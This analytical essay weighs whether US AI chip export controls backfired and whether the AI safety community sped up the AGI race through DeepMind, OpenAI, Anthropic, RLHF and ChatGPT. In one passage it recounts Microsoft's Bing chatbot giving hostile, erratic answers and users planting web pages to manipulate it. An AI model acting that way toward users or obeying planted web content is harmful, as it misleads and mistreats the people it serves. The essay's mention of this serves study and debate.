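China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in chips. The best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The full gap is probably larger than Raschka's figure, because leading American companies have stronger unreleased models.

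A gap of a few months is weak evidence that the controls have backfired, though it might suggest that they have failed. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China. An export lawyer told the outlet that some of this training may have happened in data centres outside China. If so, Chinese developers have kept up partly because they still had access to American chips, and the small gap is little evidence of how good Huawei's chips are. In Hirschman's terms, leaky controls are an example of futility rather than perversity.

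The November rule should help show how much rented chips mattered. If Chinese developers depended on them and cannot find substitutes, the gap should widen during 2027.

### What China would have done anyway

China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022. Its government adopted a national semiconductor policy in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). CSIS reports that China's capacity to make older kinds of chip grew four times as fast as global demand for them between 2014 and 2025. It says Chinese buyers are switching to domestic versions of these chips because they fear new controls, their government is pressing them to switch, and the domestic chips have improved. Only the fear of new controls clearly supports Huang's argument.

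But despite the subsidies, Chinese AI companies kept buying Nvidia's chips because they could still get them and they were better than domestic ones. By Huang's figures, Nvidia still had 95% of the market about seven years after Beijing adopted its policy. That changed later, and the controls are an obvious possible cause. The timing is the best evidence for Huang's account of the cause, although demand for AI and the quality of Chinese chips were changing at the same time.

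Beijing's limits on Nvidia imports could fit either account. Chinese leaders may have learned from the controls that Washington could cut off their supply at any moment, and limited imports in response. Or they may have wanted to protect China's chipmakers all along and waited until those companies could meet more of the demand. Public statements are unlikely to settle this, because Beijing has reasons to blame Washington either way.

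The H200 approval was a rough test of whether lifting the controls would bring Nvidia's customers back. Washington allowed sales for most of a year, but Beijing let in few chips, so Chinese chipmakers kept most of their protection from competition. A better offer might have had a different result, because Nvidia was selling an older chip with a 25% tariff and Chinese buyers knew that Washington might reverse its policy again.

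### Studies of Chinese firms

The most careful evidence that export controls can stimulate Chinese innovation comes from a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. The United States had proposed to control 77 categories of product but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported products in any of the 59 remaining categories with firms that had imported only products in the dropped ones. If the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths, the difference in how they changed after 2007 is the effect of the rule.

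| Outcome | Estimated effect of the rule |
|---|---|
| Importers' purchases of controlled products from the United States | −89.5% |
| Importers' purchases of controlled products from all foreign countries | −55.4% |
| Importers' spending on research and development (R&D) | +49.1% |
| Importers' patent applications | +41.3% |
| Importers' sales | −3.4% |
| Chinese suppliers' patent applications related to controlled products | +361% |

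The figure for suppliers looks enormous because they had applied for almost no such patents before. It amounts to about seven extra applications a year for every hundred suppliers. It also depends on using tax records that begin in 2014 to infer who supplied whom in earlier years, so some suppliers may have gained those customers because of the rule.

The results for importers are more reliable. Their patent applications still rose when the researchers compared each firm with a closely matched one, but the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. The number of applications that the Chinese authorities later granted also rose, which makes it less likely that firms were simply copying foreign inventions.

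Liu and colleagues say it is not yet known whether this innovation lasted or made Chinese firms substantially more productive. Today's AI chips also differ from the products of 2007. A chipmaker can respond to a ban by filing more patents, but it still needs advanced manufacturing equipment, which the United States and its allies also restrict.

Chinese firms seem to suffer badly when the US government puts them on its Entity List, which means that exporters generally need a licence to sell them American technology. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares 149 firms on the list with Chinese firms that are not on it, using financial data from 2012 to 2024. It estimates that being put on the list reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, but finds no significant effect on solvency.

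These firms are a small part of the 1,227 Chinese entries the researchers found on the list, because most entries lacked enough financial data. The estimates exaggerate the damage if listed firms moved business to new companies that were not on the list, which the researchers couldn't see. All three researchers work for MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, although they say they do not judge particular listing decisions.

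Albertson and colleagues also cite several papers that found more innovation at listed firms. Some of this evidence concerns R&D intensity, or research spending as a share of revenue. A rise in R&D intensity can be misleading. If a firm's revenue falls by 58% and its research budget stays the same, its R&D intensity more than doubles. Increases in patents are better evidence, but controls can also reduce patents by cutting Chinese inventors off from American collaborators.

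*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent filings in restricted technology fields with filings in other fields. American applications in China fell by 12% to 40% relative to unrestricted fields, and Chinese companies filed less abroad. The paper suggests that losing part of the American market gave Chinese companies less reason to innovate. Liu and colleagues found that firms that lost American supplies had more reason to innovate. The same control could hurt a company that sells to the United States and help one that competes with American imports.

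None of these studies isolates the effect of the AI chip controls that began in 2022. They make it plausible that the controls have led Chinese chipmakers to do more research, but they don't show how much more or whether that research has made up for the equipment the chipmakers can no longer buy.

### Who gains from the controls, and who loses

Huang's word alone is weak evidence because Nvidia has an interest in selling chips. The company's immediate loss from ending H200 sales is small, though, since $2.4 billion was about 2% of its revenue that quarter, and Kress said Nvidia had enough orders for newer chips to make up for it. The November rule could cost far more. Technopolis News cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule will cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Huang no longer ran Nvidia when he testified in December, but he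 had defended sales to China for years and still had his reputation to protect.

Chip companies also argue that lost sales leave them less money for research, which would weaken the American lead. In the ITIF economic model reported in *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), a complete break with China would cost American firms about $77 billion in semiconductor sales in the first year. Mainland Chinese firms would gain only $9 billion, less than South Korean, European, Taiwanese or Japanese firms would. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined R&D spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 leading American and allied chip companies and found no substantial evidence that the controls had so far harmed research.

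American AI companies have the opposite interest. They benefit when their Chinese rivals have less compute, and they compete with Chinese buyers for a limited supply of chips. Anthropic has publicly supported tight controls, and its support deserves as much skepticism as Nvidia's opposition.

Equipment makers have mixed interests because Chinese chip factories are their customers. Restrictions on equipment reduce their sales, but a ban on Nvidia's chips could bring them orders if China builds more factories with the tools they are still allowed to sell. Makers of high-bandwidth memory lose Chinese customers under the 2024 restrictions, but they gain when Nvidia sells H200s, which contain their memory.

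Governments and their former officials have interests too. If the 25% tariff applied to all of Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, the US government earned about $600 million from it in one quarter. McGuire worked at the National Security Council under President Biden, whose administration introduced the controls, so his reputation may depend partly on their success.

Chinese chipmakers gain from American bans and from Beijing's import limits, and they have reasons to sound confident. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. This claim could attract state support at home and help persuade Americans that the controls are pointless, so critics of the controls who quote it as evidence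 of backfire are relying on another interested party.

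## The charge that the safety community sped up the AGI race

Critics of export controls say that Washington has strengthened the rival it wanted to hold back. Critics of the safety community similarly accuse it of speeding up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Many in the community fear that companies will build AGI before anyone knows how to make it safe.

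The fullest version of the charge comes from an insider. Richard Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021. In *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), he describes how research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, helped three leading companies build more capable AI. He and other critics make four separate causal claims:

- Members of the community provided introductions, money and ideas that helped to found DeepMind and OpenAI.
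- Their research on language models, and on training those models with human feedback, led to ChatGPT.
- Some of them founded Anthropic, which gave the race another competitor.
- Their tests of what AI can do became targets for companies and investors.

Each claim combines a record of who did what with an inference that AI would otherwise have advanced more slowly. The records are mostly good, but the inferences vary widely in quality.

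### Introductions, money and ideas

Shane Legg was giving talks about the dangers of AGI before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of the company, describes how it got its first investment. According to a summary in *Book Review*, Legg took his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a convention for believers in superhuman AI. There he introduced Hassabis to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose warnings about AI had inspired much of the safety community. Yudkowsky introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel, who invested in DeepMind. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) adds that Thiel was a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and that Jaan Tallinn, another donor to the movement, was also a critical early investor in DeepMind.

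Landau-Taylor says Yudkowsky's arguments inspired OpenAI's founders too. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and co-founded OpenAI a few months later, in 2015. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the safety community, directed $30 million to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy joined OpenAI's board.

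Rivalry with DeepMind was another cause. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014, allegedly to safeguard it for humanity, but lost to Google. Hassabis hoped to avoid a race by gathering the best researchers in one team. In a passage quoted in *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the same history, Mallaby writes that Musk and Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board and then used what they heard "to double-cross" Hassabis by helping to start OpenAI.

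It is less clear that either company needed the safety community's help. By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind because he found it too expensive and too mainstream, and both Facebook and Google later tried to buy it. DeepMind therefore had other potential sources of money within a few years, though it might not have survived until then without Thiel. For OpenAI, the answer depends partly on whether Musk counts as a member of the safety community. He had absorbed the community's warnings, but it did not control how he acted on them. If critics hold the community responsible for everyone who heard its warnings, their charge becomes a version of the hype argument, in which talk of AI's power attracts founders as well as investors.

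Landau-Taylor recalls asking two leaders of the movement in 2013 whether their awareness campaign might inspire people to build the technology it warned about. He says both thought this entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risk. If he remembers correctly, the leaders knowingly took that risk, and their judgement can be criticised whether or not the campaign changed the pace of AI.

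### Making language models larger

OpenAI's first GPT language model was mainly the work of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. Dario Amodei, who had been lead author of an early paper on AI safety, then pushed to make the models much larger. In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao reports that he told her in 2019 he wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Researchers could then train it on people's feedback. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher at OpenAI, told Mallaby that they had struggled to get models to obey instructions and decided to "just make the language models stronger". Amodei later led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 Nvidia chips. Ngo understands that he also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

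The accounts conflict about the role of Paul Christiano, whose writings did most to turn the safety community towards practical work on existing kinds of AI. Referring to GPT-2, Mallaby writes that the aggressive scaling favoured by Amodei, Irving and Christiano became "the starting gun in a destabilizing AI race". Christiano told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2. He has an interest in saying so, but his denial is more credible because Ngo accepts it despite criticising him at length elsewhere.

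Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019. DeepMind's leaders mostly thought an AI would need to act in some environment, real or simulated, to become generally intelligent, so they had paid little attention to GPT-2. Irving warned his new colleagues that they were falling behind. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. This is the clearest case of a safety researcher changing a company's direction, because DeepMind had been following a different plan until he arrived. But DeepMind might have changed direction soon without him, since Hao reports that the release of GPT-3 in 2020 also persuaded it to put more resources into language models.

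Amodei probably affected OpenAI's pace more than its direction. Hao reports that several other leaders wanted a much larger model, including Sutskever, who hoped to test a scientific hypothesis, and Sam Altman, who wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible. Some researchers preferred to scale up more gradually, but Amodei insisted on using all the new chips at once.

It is harder to say whether another company would have done the same. Hao argues that only OpenAI could have started the race. After GPT-3 came out, Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, proposed pooling Google's computing power to train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. Ngo thinks Hao underestimates how fast computing power was improving, which would eventually have put such models within others' reach. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable, according to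 *Book review*, whose author is not convinced. Google's hesitation is good evidence that large language models would have arrived later without OpenAI, but it does little to show that they would never have arrived.

Ngo withdrew one accusation about this period. In January 2020 Amodei and his colleagues published a paper on "scaling laws", which describe how a language model's performance improves as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Ngo cited it as proof that Amodei would not hold back even research that directly sped up AI. Readers replied that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. In retracting the claim, Ngo explained that he had inferred Amodei's attitude from his role as team leader and senior author, though he suspected that the source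 was being too charitable. Much of his essay relies on similar inferences about motive, and often no colleague was present to correct them.

### Human feedback and ChatGPT

A language model trained only to predict text often fails to do what its user asks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) reduces this problem. People rate the model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. Christiano, Irving and their colleague Jan Leike saw RLHF as a first step towards supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check unaided.

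Safety researchers at all three companies helped to build a large language model and then trained it this way:

| Company | Large language model | Work using RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3, scaled up under Amodei | InstructGPT, the culmination of a series of papers by safety researchers |
| DeepMind | Gopher, begun by Irving and Rae | Sparrow, developed under Irving |
| Anthropic | The general assistant in the company's first alignment paper | A "helpful and harmless" assistant |

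ChatGPT combined techniques from InstructGPT with much of the code from WebGPT, a project that let a model browse the internet. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, worked on WebGPT. Ngo remembers him presenting it as alignment work, on the theory that models that could look things up would be more honest. Several safety-minded researchers joined the project. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". One commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team remembers telling the people involved, at the time, that the theory about honesty was obviously wrong.

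The community's contribution to ChatGPT is therefore well documented, but whether ChatGPT needed RLHF is less certain. Christiano has argued that ordinary training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Hassabis's testimony to the contrary is useful because he was admitting a mistake. He had expected RLHF to fail, but after seeing Sparrow he said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

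Ngo also cites an OpenAI experiment in which raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Ngo says the larger model had already been trained on examples of good answers. He needs that detail to answer Christiano, but it is not in the sentence he quotes from OpenAI. The smaller model may also have learned the tastes of the particular people judging it, and Ngo conceded in the comments that correcting for this could greatly reduce its advantage.

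### Anthropic as another competitor

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic. Landau-Taylor says they justified the move with ideas about alignment, while Hao reports that they also wanted more control over how AI developed. Members of the safety community again provided money. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, invested $500 million. Its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then the second-largest donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and overlaps heavily with the safety community.

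Anthropic's first paper described a general-purpose assistant as a laboratory for alignment. Ngo objects that the company was creating an assistant so that it would have something to make safe, rather than making an existing one safer. He thinks this removed most of the difference between alignment research and building a better product. Anthropic reasoned that researchers should tackle a problem directly if they can, and that capable general-purpose systems had finally become available to study. Both accounts can be accurate, because Anthropic is describing the purpose of the work and Ngo is describing its effect.

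Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic had a usable version of its chatbot Claude before ChatGPT came out, and kept it private for fear of speeding up the race. Ngo gives Anthropic credit for this. But according to *Book review*, OpenAI released ChatGPT hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. If that is right, Anthropic's existence as a competitor helped to start the commercial race, even though it had held Claude back.

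Anthropic's restraint did not last. In March 2023 it wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. A month later TechCrunch reported that the company was pitching investors on a model ten times as capable as the best then available, which would cost $1 billion.

A third strong company probably makes a race faster, but how much Anthropic did so depends on what its founders would have done instead. If they had stayed at OpenAI, it would have kept many of the people who built GPT-3 and might have advanced faster on its own. If they had left the industry and campaigned against large models, the race might have slowed. Critics of Anthropic's founding usually compare it with the founders leaving the industry, while defenders usually compare it with them staying at OpenAI.

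### Tests that become targets

Some safety groups measure what AI systems can do so that governments and companies can prepare for dangerous abilities. METR, a nonprofit, published the best-known result in March 2025. Its graph shows the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long those tasks take human experts. That length was doubling about every seven months. Critics, including people who helped build such tests, worry that the graph is more useful to investors than to the public. In January 2026 Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia called the performance of AI agents on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on", and cited METR's measurements.

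The critics compare METR's graph to Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would grow steadily. Gordon Moore, who ran a chip company, said in 2000 that his law had become "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chipmakers knew they would fall behind if they progressed more slowly than the curve, so they invested enough to keep up. AI companies might treat the graph the same way.

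Sequoia's article shows that investors read the graph, but not that they invested more because of it, and they had many other signs that AI was improving. Companies had also already built the models behind the original trend when METR published the graph. If the graph has become a target, performance on METR's kind of task should have improved faster since March 2025 than on other tasks of equal commercial value. General acceleration would be much weaker evidence, since more money and better methods could explain it. The graph also informs governments, and any regulation it prompts might slow AI down.

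Safety tests can have a related problem. In a reply to Ngo, one of the researchers behind the paper *Safetywashing* reported that about half the safety benchmarks they examined were highly correlated with general capabilities. A company that improves its score on one of these tests may only have built a more capable model, but can present that as progress on safety.

### Pessimization

Ngo uses "pessimization" to mean the process by which people produce the opposite of their stated goals. The safety community's goal was to advance alignment faster than capabilities. He thinks individuals failed because they could always imagine a counterfactual in which their work did little harm, and money and prestige encouraged them to believe it. He thinks the community failed as a group because its members were afraid to criticise powerful people. Ngo includes himself in these criticisms. He says prestige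 was a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and he recently discovered that he had once voted down a critical post, probably because he feared it would alienate the company.

Safety researchers commonly justified their work by saying that somebody else would build the technology anyway. Ngo replies that the "somebody else" was often another safety researcher using the same excuse. Suppose that popular chatbots will arrive in 2022 if at least one of three companies builds one, and in 2025 if none does. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing would change nothing while the other two continue, yet together the three bring chatbots forward by three years. So a researcher defending a single decision and a critic judging the whole community can both have their facts right.

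Some people also justified faster progress by arguing that it would use up the overhang and make later progress more gradual. Overhang is unused potential for progress, such as spare computing power, that developers could later exploit all at once. Ngo remembers Altman making this argument in 2022 or 2023. Ngo stopped believing Altman was sincere when he heard about Altman's plans to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power when the argument relied on that supply being limited. The plans are good evidence about Altman's motives, but people with no interest in chip factories made the same argument, and it should be answered on its merits.

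Ngo does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he does not trust his reasoning about consequences on that scale. He is confident only that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their goals should not have great power, and neither should communities that fail to hold them accountable. His charge is about judgement and integrity, so it could be fair even if the acceleration turned out to be harmless.

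The word "pessimization" implies a comparison, and commenters disagreed about which one Ngo should make. One thought it should mean leaving alignment further behind capabilities than if the community had never existed, and doubted that this had happened. Another suggested comparing the community with what it could have achieved by refusing to work on capabilities, which is a much harder standard to meet. Ngo wants people to treat an appeal to a counterfactual as rationalisation if the counterfactual is very hard to evaluate, unless the speaker has shown a lot of integrity. That rule would discourage convenient excuses, but his own account of how safety researchers sped up AI also relies on counterfactuals.

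Sam Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, agrees that alignment work has often made AI more commercially valuable and so attracted investment. His agreement makes this part of Ngo's history more credible, because it is awkward for someone in his job. But Marks does not accept that the benefits to safety were close to zero.

### Who gains from the charge

Landau-Taylor uses the charge to argue against regulation. He predicts that if the safety community convinces the US government that AI is supremely powerful, the government will develop it for military purposes, just as entrepreneurs responded to the same message by founding companies. He also sees no good reason to expect superhuman AI soon, so he treats the acceleration mainly as a sign that the movement's strategy does not work.

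Rival factions within the safety community also gain from the charge. Campaigners for a pause can use it to discredit researchers who work inside AI companies. Ngo says he is writing partly to persuade talented people to do more foundational research, the kind he does himself. One commenter suggested that he now has more status as a critic than he had at OpenAI. But he is also accusing former colleagues and admitting embarrassing things about himself, which most people would rather avoid.

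Hao and Mallaby have their own leanings. Ngo thinks Hao often tries to score points against the technology industry. According to his book's publicity, Mallaby had "unprecedented access" to Hassabis, who has reason to blame OpenAI for breaking up the single team he had hoped to lead. Rejecting the charge can be equally convenient for the people who founded and ran the competing companies, since they bear much less of the blame if a race was bound to happen.

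## How the safety community has answered the charge

Members of the safety community rarely deny that their work helped companies build better AI, but they dispute how much difference it made or argue that something else made up for it. The most detailed defence is Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), published about two months after ChatGPT came out. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, challenged it in the comments, and the two put numbers on their disagreement, which people in backfire disputes seldom do.

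### How much sooner AGI might arrive

Christiano argues that safety researchers probably cause only a small part of AI progress, because they are a small share of the people working on AI and mostly do not try to speed it up. In a footnote he added later, he guesses that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

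Habryka thought the effect was much larger. He guessed that ChatGPT alone led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

Christiano at first thought a $10 billion effect was unreasonably large. Many other things had affected investment, such as Google's decisions and the release of GPT-3, and he thought effects this large would add up to far more than the actual variation. But he soon realized that when causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up, so if investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred causes could each move it by $10 billion (100 × 10² = 100²).

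Habryka and Christiano had also been thinking of different totals for AI spending. Habryka was counting everything that companies and governments spent on AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Another commenter thought this much too high. On Habryka's figures, $10 billion is an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was happy to accept that, and guessed that the increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks.

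Habryka replied that money attracted by ChatGPT would go more directly into AGI than most AI spending does, so each dollar would speed it up three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. Habryka's own estimate was higher because he also allowed for knock-on investment and for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much fiercer.

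| Assumption | How much sooner AGI arrives |
|---|---|
| Investment rises by 2–5% in a single year (Christiano) | Less than 1 week |
| Total investment rises by 2–5% (Christiano) | 1–2 weeks |
| The same, with Habryka's multiplier | 3–10 weeks |
| All effects of releasing ChatGPT (Christiano) | 1–4 weeks |
| All effects of releasing ChatGPT (Habryka) | 8–16 weeks |

The charge against Christiano is about RLHF, so only RLHF's share of these ChatGPT figures counts toward it. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought a version trained without RLHF would have done about as well, which would make its share close to zero. This disagreement affects the answer more than the multiplier does.

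The time saved also depends heavily on how fast investment is growing. Christiano did not show how he turned percentages into weeks, but a simple model gives similar results. If spending doubles every year, a lasting increase of 2% to 5% brings it to any given level 1.5 to 3.7 weeks sooner. If spending grows by only 20% a year, the same increase saves 6 to 14 weeks. The increase saves less time when spending grows quickly because growth would soon have supplied the extra money anyway.

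Later evidence suggests that $10 billion was too low. Habryka raised his estimate by half within weeks, when analysts reported that ChatGPT was the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Funding for generative AI then rose by about $22 billion from its 2022 level, more than twice the original $10 billion, excluding what Google and Microsoft spent internally. Ngo's *What just happened?* cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. If ChatGPT caused even a modest part of that boom, it was responsible for far more than $10 billion.

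But a larger sum does not necessarily mean a longer acceleration. Christiano expected that, even without ChatGPT, the public would have noticed how good language models had become when GPT-4 came out, if not sooner. That was in March 2023, about fifteen weeks after ChatGPT's release. If GPT-4 would have started the same boom, ChatGPT brought it forward by no more than those fifteen weeks, however large the boom became. But OpenAI also used RLHF to train GPT-4, so this reply works only if a chatbot could have succeeded without RLHF.

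### Whether chatbots needed RLHF

Christiano credits ChatGPT's success mainly to its design as a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use. He also thinks people had not realised how much language models had improved since GPT-3. Habryka considers RLHF essential. Three comparisons are relevant to this disagreement, but each has problems.

OpenAI released two versions of GPT-3.5 that differed mainly in their training. It trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers, including model outputs that people had rated highly, and used full RLHF for text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that text-davinci-003 was better by a real but modest amount. But text-davinci-002 had already learned from human ratings in a simpler way, so the comparison may understate what human feedback contributed. OpenAI may also have changed the training data, which could bias the result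 in either direction. One commenter who had tested the older model in conversation found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out.

The InstructGPT experiment, in which a small model trained with RLHF beat a much larger one, may be weaker evidence for Habryka than it looks. If the larger model was plain GPT-3, the result shows only that a model needs some training in following instructions, which Christiano accepts. A test of whether RLHF was necessary would compare the small model with one trained to imitate good conversations. Ngo also complains that Christiano had helped to publish this result and did not mention it in his defence. That is a fair criticism of the defence, but it does not show that RLHF was necessary.

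The third comparison is with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which became notorious in February 2023 for hostile and erratic answers. Habryka, relying on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen, believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and he called the result "economically unviable". Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since Bing repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, two models trained without RLHF, did not. Unlike ChatGPT at the time, Bing could also search the web, and users planted pages there to manipulate it.

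One commenter suggested that RLHF mainly prevents bad answers and does little to improve good ones. This would explain why the two versions of GPT-3.5 seemed similar in ordinary tests while Bing did so badly in public. A large company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries most about its worst answers, so RLHF probably mattered more commercially than Christiano conceded. A competent team might still have achieved most of the same benefit without it.

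### Others would have done it anyway

Christiano says that somebody was always going to develop RLHF, and that more people would have tried as chatbots became more profitable. He names John Schulman, whose team he believes built ChatGPT, as someone who would have developed it or found something equally good. Naming a person makes the claim easier to check. Habryka replies that Schulman had safety motives of his own and might have stayed away from RLHF if others had argued that it would speed up commercial AI.

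Habryka could find no RLHF team at a company that Christiano and his colleagues had not influenced. Anthropic had an RLHF team, but many of its staff had come from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF with Christiano, led DeepMind's. More than two years passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without an independent team appearing, which is moderately good evidence that other groups were not about to develop RLHF.

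The defence that RLHF was coming anyway also weakens the case for having developed it, because its safety benefits would have come anyway too. Christiano replies that developing it earlier let researchers start on harder problems sooner. But it also gave companies a better product sooner. A commenter on Ngo's essay called the general mistake "a kind of accounting fraud", in which people take credit for the good effects of their work and assume that the bad effects would have happened anyway.

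Chain-of-thought prompting is a case where some people did hold back. The technique is to ask a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which makes it better at many problems. According to Ngo, a pseudonymous researcher called Janus knew about it more than a year before it became mainstream but did not publicise it widely because she feared accelerating AI. Another commenter urged the open-source research group EleutherAI to keep similarly quiet. Other researchers popularised the technique anyway, but only after that year had passed. The delay Janus caused may have been much shorter, since the technique might not have spread at once if she had announced it. Still, even if somebody else would eventually have publicised it, her silence could still have delayed it by many months.

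*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a 2026 reply to an earlier post by Ngo, applies the defence to the whole industry, arguing that if the more cautious companies had agreed to slow down, less cautious ones would soon have overtaken them. It points out that in July 2024 an open model from Meta was only one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, and that a year later Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, matched OpenAI's o3. This is a good argument about 2024 and 2025, but it hardly applies to 2020, because Meta and xAI built these models after ChatGPT had shown there was a huge market for them.

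Another commenter on Ngo's essay argued that unrelated organisations had been scaling up AI models since 2012, so the safety community had brought AI forward by 24 to 48 months at most. The commenter meant this as reassurance, but that upper limit is at least a hundred times the few days that Christiano estimated for his own work.

### What lost time costs

Christiano also argues that if he sped up AI by a week in 2018, the lost week mattered little, because so few people were then working to reduce the risks from AI. The world would have spent a week less with the weak models of 2018 and reached every later stage a week earlier. That loss is small if researchers learn mainly by studying the latest models, but larger if they need a certain number of years to think, whatever models they have.

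Nate Soares, of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds the second view. He distinguishes between parallel work, which many people can do at once, and serial work, in which each step depends on the one before. Thousands of people could study a model's behaviour at the same time, but adding people would not have produced general relativity in a month. In his example, AGI is 26 years away and the serial part of alignment takes 25. A project that brings AGI forward by two years leaves only 24 years, so it is fatal even if it also completes 900 researcher-years of parallel work.

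Soares uses this to reject the common argument that a project is worthwhile if it advances alignment more than capabilities. The conclusion depends on the size of the speed-up. In his example, a project that took away two weeks would do no harm, because a year would still be left over. But 26 such projects would use up that year, though each team could truthfully say that its contribution was tiny. Nobody knows how much serial work alignment requires, or whether it requires any theoretical breakthrough. Soares is more favourable to some theoretical research that might also advance capabilities. His own institute had long specialised in such research, but the exception does follow from his premise that serial work is the bottleneck.

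People who believe in an overhang draw the opposite conclusion about speed. They care most about how long the world spends with AI that is nearly dangerous, because they expect researchers to learn most then. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous when developers use 100 units of computing power and uncontrollable at 400. If developers reach 100 when the world's chips can provide no more than that, and supply doubles every year, they need two more years to reach 400. If they hold back until 400 units are available, they could go from 100 to 400 as fast as they can spend the money. Christiano similarly would rather the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because spending could rise more suddenly if it cost $1 billion.

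The overhang argument assumes early progress does not speed up the supply of chips. If an early success attracts so much investment that supply quadruples every year, the two years shrink to one. Enormous spending on data centres followed the release of ChatGPT. Ngo quotes a report that five technology companies now invest more than the world invests in producing oil and natural gas. One commenter, who had once found the overhang argument extremely convincing, now thinks delaying language models by four years would not have made later progress much faster. Sam Marks, the Anthropic researcher who defends much of Christiano's record, calls the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

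Defenders can reply that a later race would have produced an even steeper rise in chip production. They also disagree with Ngo's view that the hardware overhang would become irrelevant if AI began to improve its own software without needing more chips. One commenter answered that this process would still run more slowly on fewer chips, so it would be better for it to start early. Another pointed out that it now seems likely to start just as chip investment is growing fastest. Christiano claimed only that overhang effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing down, which implies that some benefit remains.

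### Keeping cautious people in the lead

Some members of the safety community accept that they sped up AI but argue that having cautious people in charge was worth it. One commenter asked Ngo to imagine that everyone worried about extinction had stayed out of the industry for the past fifteen years. The commenter argued that Google, Facebook and Nvidia would still have developed AI, but more slowly. Their leaders would not have warned anyone about it and might have lobbied against outsiders who did.

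This defence requires a way of telling who is cautious. Ngo says the community has relied far too much on people saying they care about the risk, and its early trust in OpenAI supports his point. The defence can also justify opposite decisions. Ngo praises Anthropic for keeping its first chatbot private in 2022, while another commenter thinks that releasing it first might have won Anthropic the mass market and the political influence that came with it. If a cautious company is right to hold back and also right to go first, observers cannot use either decision to judge whether its caution is real.

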